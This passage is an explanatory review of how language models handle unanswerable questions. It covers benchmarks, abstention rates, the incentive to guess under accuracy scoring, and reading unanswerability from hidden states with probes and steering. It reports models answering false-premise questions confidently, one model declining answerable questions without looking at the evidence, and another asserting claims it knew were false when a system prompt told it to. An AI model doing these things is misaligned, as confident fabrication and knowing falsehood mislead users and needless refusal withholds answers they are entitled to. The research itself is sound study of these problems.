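# Internal signals of unanswerable questions and their use for abstention

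## What makes a question unanswerable, and what counts as abstaining?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text one fragment at a time. Given a question, it usually produces something in the form of an answer, and it can do so even when the question has none. Researchers call a question unanswerable when no answer to it has adequate support, for example because the user left something out, because nobody knows, or because the model never learned the relevant fact. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. In recent years, researchers have found that they can often tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones using the numbers a model computes while processing them, even when the model goes on to answer. Much of the interest in this finding is in whether a system could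 use those numbers to abstain when it should.

The cotangent of −540° does not exist, because cotangent is cosine divided by sine and the sine of −540° is zero. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) nonetheless records a model answering 0 when asked to compute it. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) includes the question "How many eyes does the sun have?" A model should not answer any of these questions as put, but it would be odd to give the dog's owner the same reply as the person asking about the sun.

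### Grounds of unanswerability

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) calls the reason a question has no justified answer its "ground of unanswerability". Published taxonomies classify unanswerable questions differently, but seven grounds cover most of the questions researchers use.

- **Information missing from the question.** In a word problem from Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, and Mark has 50% more than Eric. The problem asks for the total but never gives Eric's score. The dog's dose belongs here too.
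- **Information missing from a supplied passage.** The model receives a text and a question about it, and the text does not contain the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, show a passage that mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The question asks for the treaty's name, which the passage does not give.
- **Formal impossibility.** The question breaks a rule of mathematics or of a programming language, as cot(−540°) does. The Python expression (1).startswith("1") is another case: it applies an operation for text to a number, so running it produces an error.
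- **False premise.** The question takes for granted something untrue. "How many eyes does the sun have?" presupposes that the sun has eyes. "Does the sun have eyes?" presupposes no such thing, and its answer is simply no.
- **A fact nobody knows.** Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, give the example "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" Unsolved problems in science belong here as well. Extra detail from the user would not help.
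- **A matter of opinion.** One question in Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, is whether you would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea.
- **A fact this particular model never learned.** The question has a correct answer that someone could look up, but the model cannot produce it. Events after the end of the model's training data are a common source of such questions.

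The last ground for calling a question unanswerable depends on the model. No model can find a value for cot(−540°) or work out Eric's score, but an obscure date may be out of reach for a small model and easy for a larger one. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into its benchmark. It uses "data uncertainty" for questions that lack a unique answer because of ambiguity or missing information, and it fixes those labels in advance. "Model uncertainty" covers questions that have a unique answer but exceed what a given model can do unaided. This label can't be assigned until the model has been run, and it applies only if the model gets the question wrong.

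Whether a question about a passage is answerable also depends on the passage. A better passage would make an unanswerable question answerable, and a model may even have learned the answer in training. When selecting datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues dropped one collection of web-search questions because many were answerable without a passage. Whether a model should answer from memory in such cases depends on its instructions.

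The grounds for unanswerability can overlap. Sun and colleagues include a problem about fitting triangles of zero height into a square, which could count as a formal impossibility or a false premise. Papers also use similar terms for different grounds. Du and Hu use "epistemic unanswerability" for answers absent from a passage, whereas Kamiński and colleagues use "epistemic unknowability" for facts nobody knows. A result about "epistemic" questions in one paper may therefore have little bearing on the other.

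### What counts as abstaining

Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, as any response that refrains from directly answering the question. "I don't know" qualifies, and so does a longer reply that points out what is wrong with the question. The appropriate form depends on the ground:

- If the question lacks a quantity, the model should ask for it.
- If the passage lacks the answer, the model should say that the passage does not contain it.
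- If the expression is undefined, the model should say so and name the rule.
- If the premise is false, the model should reject or correct it. Asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, it should reply that tigers do not lay eggs.
- If nobody knows, the model should say that, perhaps with an account of the competing views. Much the same goes for matters of opinion.
- If the model itself lacks the fact, it should say "I don't know", or look the fact up where it has a search tool.

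This is why Ren and colleagues object to treating every abstention as a generic "I don't know". A user who gets that reply cannot tell whether to rephrase the question or consult a better source, and an automated system has no basis for choosing between asking a clarifying question and searching the web.

Even the choice to ask for clarification can depend on what the model knows. One prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) lets the model answer, clarify or abstain. It instructs the model to answer an ambiguous question if it could not reliably give a different answer under any other reading. Suppose a question about a World Cup final could refer to football or rugby, and the model knows only the football result. Asking which sport the user means would gain little, because the model could not give the rugby result anyway. The drawback of this rule is that a user who meant rugby would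 receive the football score.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a model that answers without sufficient knowledge, instead of abstaining, as answering a different question from the one the user asked. If a problem is underspecified, the model fills in the missing detail. If a question has a false premise, the model treats the premise as true or changes it without saying so. If a question is a matter of opinion, the model may answer as though the user had asked what most people think.

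Researchers disagree about which responses count as abstention. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) argue that a model can answer a question with a false presupposition by stating the presupposition and correcting it. Kirichenko and colleagues count the same correction as abstaining, even if the model then answers a repaired version of the question. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions. It also recognises partial abstention, such as when a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess.

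These choices affect reported abstention rates, so rates from different papers are only loosely comparable. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) credit a model only if its final answer is exactly "I don't know." Sun and colleagues use a looser standard, counting an algebraic expression that contains an unknown as a sign that the model noticed the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues leave the decision to a second language model, whose judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

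A model may also decline because it classifies a request as harmful or against its developer's policy. This is a safety refusal, whereas in a knowledge refusal the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Software that searches responses for stock phrases can easily confuse the two, because the wording can be identical ("I'm sorry, I can't help with that"). Wen and colleagues count both as abstention. They propose that a system should decline if the question is unanswerable, if the model's confidence is too low, or if the request or the response conflicts with human values. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude safety items because they study uncertainty, not compliance. The narrower usage is better for studying unanswerable questions, because a request for instructions to build a weapon usually has a correct answer, which is withheld for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. Du and Hu also report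 that the two cases look different inside the model.

### Tokens, hidden states and the tools for reading them

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, in the two models studied in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025), the word "unanswerable" begins with the token "un". The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model represents each token by a list of numbers, called activations. This list is the token's hidden state. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the two models, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

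Each layer updates a token's hidden state using the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the hidden state of the prompt's last token can carry information about the whole question. Researchers usually measure hidden states at or near this token, before the model starts its response. Kamiński and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, and Lavi and colleagues use the formatting tokens that chat software inserts between the user's message and the reply.

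A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property of the input varies. If the answerable questions in a sample cluster around one point and the unanswerable ones around another, the vector from the first point to the second is a candidate direction for unanswerability. A new question is scored by how far it lies along that vector.

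A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states without changing the model. Kamiński and colleagues use logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the hidden state and combines the weighted numbers into a score. They train it on examples labeled "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information that tracks the labels, but the model may not use that information when it responds.

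Sparse autoencoders let researchers search without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Since only a few features are active at a time, a researcher can look at the texts that activate one of them and guess what it represents. The guess may be wrong and needs testing.

Steering is one such test. The researcher adds a direction to the model's hidden states during a run, or subtracts it from them, and lets the model finish its response. If adding the direction makes the model abstain more often and adding a random direction does not, the direction can influence behaviour.

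Transfer is how well a detector trained on one dataset works on another without changes. A gate is a rule that makes the system abstain or ask a question when a detector's score passes a threshold. A detector's errors carry over to its gate, so how researchers measure those errors matters a good deal.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten questions, and a higher score means a question is more likely to be unanswerable. Four of the questions are unanswerable and receive 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The six answerable ones receive 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags five questions, three of them unanswerable.

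Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the detector catches, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable, here 3 of 5, or 60%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 67%. If the system declines every flagged question, the two false alarms may be over-abstention, which means declining a question the model could have answered correctly.

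At a threshold of 0.75, the detector flags only two questions, both unanswerable, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%. F1 is still 67%, although a user would immediately notice the difference between the two thresholds. A system that declines every question detects nothing, but still has a recall of 100% and an F1 of 57%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can be computed without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the unanswerable question scores higher in 20, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUROC means that a good threshold may exist for that set of questions, but it doesn't identify the threshold or show whether the same one would work for another set.

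Recall, precision and F1 apply equally to a model's own behaviour, with "the model abstained" in place of "the detector flagged". However, F1 means something different in some older work. In the SQuAD tests of Rajpurkar and colleagues, it measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, and a correct abstention gets full marks. A system that always abstains scores 48.9% on their test set because 48.9% of the questions are unanswerable.

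### The recurring datasets

Most of the evidence comes from eight datasets. Seven are from papers already introduced, including SUM, which Shi and colleagues built. The eighth, *MuSiQue* (2021), consists of questions that require several facts in sequence. For example, to say who succeeded the first president of Namibia, one must first identify that president, Sam Nujoma, and then find his successor.

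| Dataset | Main ground | Source of the unanswerable items | Answerable items for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Missing from the passage | Crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that a given paragraph cannot answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the paragraph | Existing questions about the same paragraphs |
| MuSiQue | Missing from the passage | The builders removed the answer to one step from all the paragraphs supplied | The same question with every step covered |
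| SUM | Missing from the question | OpenAI's o3-mini model edited competition mathematics problems; people verified 246 test items | The original problems |
| UMWP | Missing from the question | Two annotators edited school word problems; three volunteers had to agree on each of the 2,600 items | 2,600 problems from the same sources |
| SelfAware | Nobody knows; opinion | 1,032 questions from sites such as Quora that three analysts all judged unanswerable | 2,337 similar questions from other datasets |
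| KUQ | Nobody knows; opinion; others | Crowdworkers wrote 3,437 questions in six categories | 3,447 similar questions from other datasets |
| CREPE | False premise | Annotators labelled about 8,400 real Reddit questions with the help of the top-voted comment; about a quarter had false premises | The remaining Reddit questions |
| FalseQA | False premise | Twenty annotators wrote 2,365 questions | The same questions, minimally edited to make the premise true |

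The "main ground" column is a simplification, because these datasets mix several kinds of question. SUM and UMWP share five types of edit, including vague quantities, unrealistic conditions and the removal of the question. One SUM edit takes a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 and replaces that range with "some positive integers". Yin and colleagues found that about 10% of a sample from SelfAware were mathematical problems with too many variables. KUQ includes ambiguous questions, false assumptions and counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if the United States had lost its war of independence. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude the counterfactuals from their benchmark, on the reasonable view that the user may want speculation.

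The source of a dataset's answerable questions affects what a detector's score on it shows. In FalseQA and MuSiQue, each unanswerable question is paired with a nearly identical answerable one, so a detector cannot succeed by recognising a topic or style. In SelfAware and KUQ, the answerable questions are trivia and reading-comprehension items, while the unanswerable ones come from web forums or crowdworkers. Kamiński and colleagues tested how well wording alone separates the two groups, using a simple classifier given only the words in each question and no hidden states. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on both datasets. On SUM and MuSiQue, where they used closely matched pairs, it scored 0.24 and 0.48, no better than guessing. A probe that scores well on SelfAware may therefore have learned little more than how people phrase philosophical questions.

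Different versions of a dataset can also share a name. Both Lavi and colleagues and Kamiński and colleagues use a variant of MuSiQue that replaces a paragraph containing needed information with a similar but unhelpful one.

The labels contain errors as well. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of their unanswerable questions and found that 7 had answers. Shi and colleagues reviewed a sample of o3-mini's edits and judged about 87% correct. Lavi and colleagues examined cases where their detector seemed to fail and found that the label was wrong in 26% of them. People also disagree with some of the labels. Two volunteers who judged 100 SelfAware questions averaged an F1 of 85%, and five volunteers averaged 93% on a sample of UMWP.

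## How often do language models answer questions that have no answer?

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models in 2025. Averaged across datasets, the best model answered 29% of the questions it should have declined, and the worst answered 57%. All 20 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these figures do not describe current systems. Researchers still use the benchmark, and its breakdown of results by why a question is unanswerable helps interpret the more scattered results for newer models.

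### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 datasets and kept 17 that contain questions on which a model should abstain. They built three more from tests of mathematics and science (GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA), pairing each original problem with a copy in which everything before the final question was deleted. The full benchmark has more than 35,000 questions. They tested models ranging from commercial systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 to open models with 7 billion parameters, including several versions of the same model at different stages of training.

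Llama 3.1 8B, the language model that judged the responses, found 83% of the abstentions in a sample that people had labelled, and 86% of the responses it counted as abstentions were correctly classified. The judge's prompt included the correct label for each question, with a warning that the label might be wrong. This may have made the models seem better at abstaining than they were, because a judge may be more likely to count a vague reply as an abstention when its prompt labels the question unanswerable.

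The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. Precision was close to 100% on most datasets, so these models rarely declined questions they should have answered. Recall depended heavily on why a question was unanswerable. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose average recall (66%) was close to GPT-4o's (69%). "Underspecified context" covers missing quantities and missing passages.

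| Category | Example | Llama 3.1 8B abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Stale (the answer may have changed since training) | What is the audience score of a television series' latest season? | 95% |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | 82% |
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor of our time? | 73% |
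| Underspecified context | A counselor advised Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? | 69% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |

This model did worst on questions with false premises. When given the Orwell question, OLMo 7B, another small model, answered that Orwell began the book in 1938 and finished it in 1939.

The averages also hide large differences within a category. Recall ran from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions from which the researchers had removed every detail about the patient. Question format may be part of the reason. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the truncated GSM8K problems, which are open-ended, but on only 53% of the truncated GPQA problems, which are also multiple-choice, with four possible answers.

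Larger models did little better. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

Training a model to reason at length before answering made abstention worse. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions, and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning abstained on 46%. For Qwen 2.5 32B and its reasoning version, s1.1, the figures were 71% and 43%. Kirichenko and colleagues report an average fall of 24 percentage points, which is about a third of the original abstentions, while accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly. However, two pairs of models are a small sample, and OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 66%, about the same as the ordinary models.

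Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's question. It told the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often with this prompt, with little loss of precision. If the prompt had only made the models more reluctant to answer, they would have started declining answerable questions too, and precision would have dropped. The models could apparently already distinguish many of these questions from answerable ones, but did not act on the difference by default. This partly counts against the researchers' own view, which is that a prompt probably can't repair what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty.

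These results don't give a rate for ordinary use, which would depend on what people ask. *EARS* (2026) objects that benchmarks made by altering answerable questions may not resemble real requests. Some items in AbstentionBench are indeed unlike real requests. For example, one truncated GPQA problem consists of "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" and four options about parts of a cell.

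### Results from 2026

The gap between ordinary and reasoning models persists in newer open models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which pairs school mathematics problems with copies that lack one quantity. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The ordinary versions of these models were, on the whole, better at abstaining than at answering.

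Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 of the questions to people. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the 83 participants whose data the researchers kept. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who saw examples of both kinds of question beforehand and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a free response.

Many of the newest commercial models decline unanswerable questions much more reliably, at least when abstaining is an explicit option. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about land change in satellite images, and every answer field accepts "insufficient evidence". That is the correct answer to 12 of the questions, which each model attempted three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 runs, but Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5.

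Over-abstention was common in some of these models, though rare among the 2025 models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose "insufficient evidence" in 39% of its runs on questions about recognising what the images showed, all of which had answers. It usually did so without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions all three times, yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. GPT-6 Astra's higher abstention rate did come with higher accuracy when it answered. On recognition questions that needed a map, it abstained in 59% of runs and was right in 98% of the rest, compared with 9% and 76% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

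Models may behave differently when a question has an answer that they never learned. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall on questions that have answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined. In May 2026 the website Live in the Future listed rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it must have got about 37% wrong and declined about 6%.

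Greater factual accuracy also does not ensure that a model will abstain when it lacks the answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience but ranked 15th at avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI.

Developers also report on honesty in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers invented facts and resistance to false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, reports that the model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. But in September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompt instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

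### The incentive to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the problem to how developers train and score models. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Their explanation covers each of the two main stages of training separately.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen them cannot infer them. Nobody could work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate has a lower bound:

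error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. The misclassification rate is the model's error rate when it is used to classify responses as valid or wrong, with a response counted as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the test responses are valid and half are random errors. The other two terms are usually small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, that pretraining tends to remove. The bound therefore implies that a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will also generate false ones. In a related result, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least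 about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers optimise models for tests that give no credit for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave none, and the tenth gave partial credit.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. For a model that is 10% confident in its best guess, the expected score is 0.1 points for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining at any confidence above zero.

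If a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score from guessing at confidence p is p − (1 − p)L. To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner can set L = t/(1 − t). When p equals t, the expected score is t − (1 − t) × t/(1 − t) = 0, the same as for abstaining. It is positive above t and negative below.

| Confidence in the guess | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
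|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When a question has no answer, no guess can be right, so guessing and abstaining both get zero points under the usual scoring. A model that is unsure whether a question is answerable therefore does best to treat it as answerable.

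*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how accuracy scores can count against a more careful system. The researchers tested four models from the second half of 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5 answered 49% correctly and about 44% wrongly. When it answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent, wrong answers fell to about 14% and correct ones to 42%. The original therefore ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, the more careful version scores 0.28 and the original 0.05. The other three models (Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) showed the same pattern.

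They propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, and doing so in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already care about, because a separate hallucination test would carry too little weight against all the others. When the researchers stated the rule, the models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. With stakes equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

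### Objections to the incentive account

Those negative scores fit the common objection that better incentives cannot help a model that is unable to detect its own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that the information needed to separate correct answers from errors is often absent even from a model's hidden states. Its evidence includes high-confidence errors and truthfulness probes that work poorly on new kinds of data. If this is right, a model can avoid such errors only by also declining many questions it would have answered correctly.

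*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) treats hallucination as a property of the architecture. On this view, incentives may make guesses less frequent but cannot give a model a sense of reference or truth. Kalai and colleagues dispute claims that hallucination is inevitable, arguing that a system with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's web article on the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise says that models can abstain when uncertain.

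The reply refutes strict inevitability, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about models in general use, because abstaining "when uncertain" helps only if a model's uncertainty tracks its errors. There is some evidence that it can, as GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning. But a model can also assign high confidence to a false answer. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that better calibration would help but notes that abstention cannot fix errors that come from representing the world incorrectly.

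A confidence threshold may also be the wrong tool for some unanswerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes doubt about whether an answer is correct from doubt about whether the question can be answered. In five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, detecting unanswerable questions required a different signal from detecting wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their theory. Their definition of an error considers only the prompt and response, so if a user asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about mobile phones does not count as an error.

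Training after the first stage can also reduce guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive stages of one 70-billion-parameter model. Its average abstention recall rose from 49% after pretraining to 57% after fine-tuning on example responses and 67% after training on preferences between responses, then fell to 66% after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Some developers now reward abstention directly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for instance, describes a family of open models whose training data include questions with "I don't know" as the correct response. This is compatible with the incentive account, in which guessing results from particular scoring rules and different rules would produce different behaviour.

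The account does not establish how much of the problem is due to incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of capability and a reward for answering, but do not separate the two experimentally. The model that dated Orwell's *Tom Sawyer* to 1938 may have failed to register that Mark Twain wrote the book, or it may have registered the mistake and supplied a date anyway because its training favoured replies in the form of an answer. The response would look the same in either case, but the remedies differ. A model that fails to detect the problem needs better knowledge or reasoning, whereas one that detects it and answers anyway already contains information that a gate could use. Researchers have to look at the model's hidden states as well as its answers to tell which is happening.

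## Can unanswerability be read from a model's hidden states?

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) looked for internal signs of unanswerability in three models: Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). Later researchers have reused its datasets and methods.

They studied only one kind of unanswerable question, in which the supplied passage doesn't contain the answer. Their questions came from SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and Natural Questions. The last is a collection of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia articles in which annotators have marked the answers. To make an unanswerable item from it, the researchers paired a search with a similar-looking but unmarked paragraph from the same article.

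### The first evidence

The models rarely abstained when the prompt only told them to answer the question. The researchers then added a hint, an instruction to reply "unanswerable" (or "N/A" for MuSiQue) if there was no answer. On Natural Questions, this raised Flan-T5's F1 for abstaining from 5.7 to 85.6. However, with the hint, the models gave about 7% fewer exactly correct answers to answerable questions.

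Abstentions also appeared among the models' lower-ranked responses. Beam search keeps several of the most probable responses while a model generates text, then returns the top one. Slobodkin and colleagues kept up to seven responses and checked whether any declined to answer. Abstaining whenever any of the top three responses declined to answer raised Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD from 50.1 to 65.4.

Finally, they trained a logistic regression probe for each model and dataset, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. The probe's input was the final layer's hidden state at the first generated token. The table compares the probes' F1 with that of the models' own responses.

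| Model | Dataset | Responses, plain prompt | Responses, with hint | Probe, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | SQuAD | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Flan-T5 | Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Flan-T5 | MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | SQuAD | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| Flan-UL2 | MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 |
| OPT-IML | SQuAD | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
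| OPT-IML | Natural Questions | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| OPT-IML | MuSiQue | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 |

The probes did far better than the models' responses to the same plain prompt. But on SQuAD and Natural Questions, the hint brought the responses to about the probes' level.

Some of the probe scores are less impressive than they look, because F1 depends on the share of unanswerable questions, which differs between test sets. In Natural Questions the share is 69%, so a system that declined every question would have an F1 of 81.6, not far below the probes. The same system would score 66.7 on SQuAD and 57.4 on MuSiQue, where the probes outperform it by a wider margin.

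Slobodkin and colleagues used a different baseline, a classifier trained on the model's first layer, which scored between 15 and 48. This baseline is easy to beat because the first layer represents a token on its own, before the model has combined it with the rest of the text. A probe that recognised only a topic or a turn of phrase would probably score higher.

The researchers also plotted the final-layer states in three dimensions. Unanswerable questions that a model had answered formed a group between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had declined. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the other two, but with lower scores.

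None of this shows that the models use the information. To test that, Slobodkin and colleagues altered Flan-UL2's final-layer state as it generated its first token, changing the state as little as possible while removing everything a linear classifier could use to recover the answerability labels. F1 for abstaining on SQuAD fell from 50.1 to 31.2, or from 65.4 to 32.7 when lower-ranked responses counted, so the erased information affected whether the model abstained. But the share of answerable questions it answered exactly also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the change did some general damage. The researchers do not report erasing an unrelated direction, which would have shown how much of the drop in abstention F1 came from that damage.

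### From hidden states to a score

Researchers mostly build these detectors in one of two ways. One is a logistic probe. If h is the hidden state, w the probe's list of weights and b a constant, the estimated probability that the question is unanswerable is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The term w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for examples labelled unanswerable and close to 0 for the others. It does this by minimising the average loss over all the examples, where the loss is −log p for an unanswerable example and −log(1 − p) for an answerable one, usually with an added penalty on large weights.

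The other method needs no such fitting. The researcher averages the hidden states of the unanswerable examples (μ_U) and of the answerable ones (μ_A), and takes the difference:

v = μ_U − μ_A

Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector, v̂. A new question's score is h·v̂, the projection of h onto v̂, and the detector flags the question if the score is above a threshold.

For example, suppose each hidden state contains only two numbers. Two answerable questions have the states (1, 2) and (3, 2), and two unanswerable ones have (4, 5) and (6, 7).

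1. The averages are (2, 2) for the answerable questions and (5, 6) for the unanswerable ones, so the direction is (3, 4).
2. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8).
3. The answerable questions score 2.2 and 3.4, and the unanswerable ones 6.4 and 9.2.
4. A threshold of 4.9 lies halfway between the two closest scores, 3.4 and 6.4.
5. A new question with the state (2, 5) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2, so the detector flags it.

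The difference in means ignores how hidden states vary within each group. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes a standard way to account for this, which is to multiply v by the inverse of a matrix recording how much each number in the hidden state varies within the groups and which numbers vary together. In the example, this gives (−1, 5). The answerable questions now score 9 and 7, and the unanswerable ones score 21 and 29. The gap between the groups is about 55% of the total range, up from 43%.

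The new direction gives the first number a negative weight, even though the unanswerable questions have higher values there, because it uses the first number to cancel out variation in the second. This correction could do harm in another dataset if the two numbers vary together differently. A logistic probe can depend on such patterns too. It finds the same direction as this method when the samples are large and the groups have the same bell-shaped spread, but it may find a different one when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as is usual here.

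Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a property is usually not the best for steering. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best detection directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But when both had the same side effects on unrelated text, steering with the best detection direction for truthfulness changed the models' preference between true and false answers 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference in means.

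### Choosing a direction by its effect

Lavi and colleagues used differences in means, but chose among them by their effect on the model's response. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B-IT, and four datasets in which the answer may be missing from a passage. Slobodkin and colleagues had used three of these datasets. The fourth, RepLiQA, contains questions about documents that people wrote for the dataset and that do not appear on the web, so a model cannot answer from memory. They prompted the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage did not contain the answer.

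For every layer, and for each formatting token after the user's message, the researchers computed the difference in means between 600 unanswerable and 600 answerable questions. They then added each of these candidates to the model's hidden states on a separate set of questions and measured the average of

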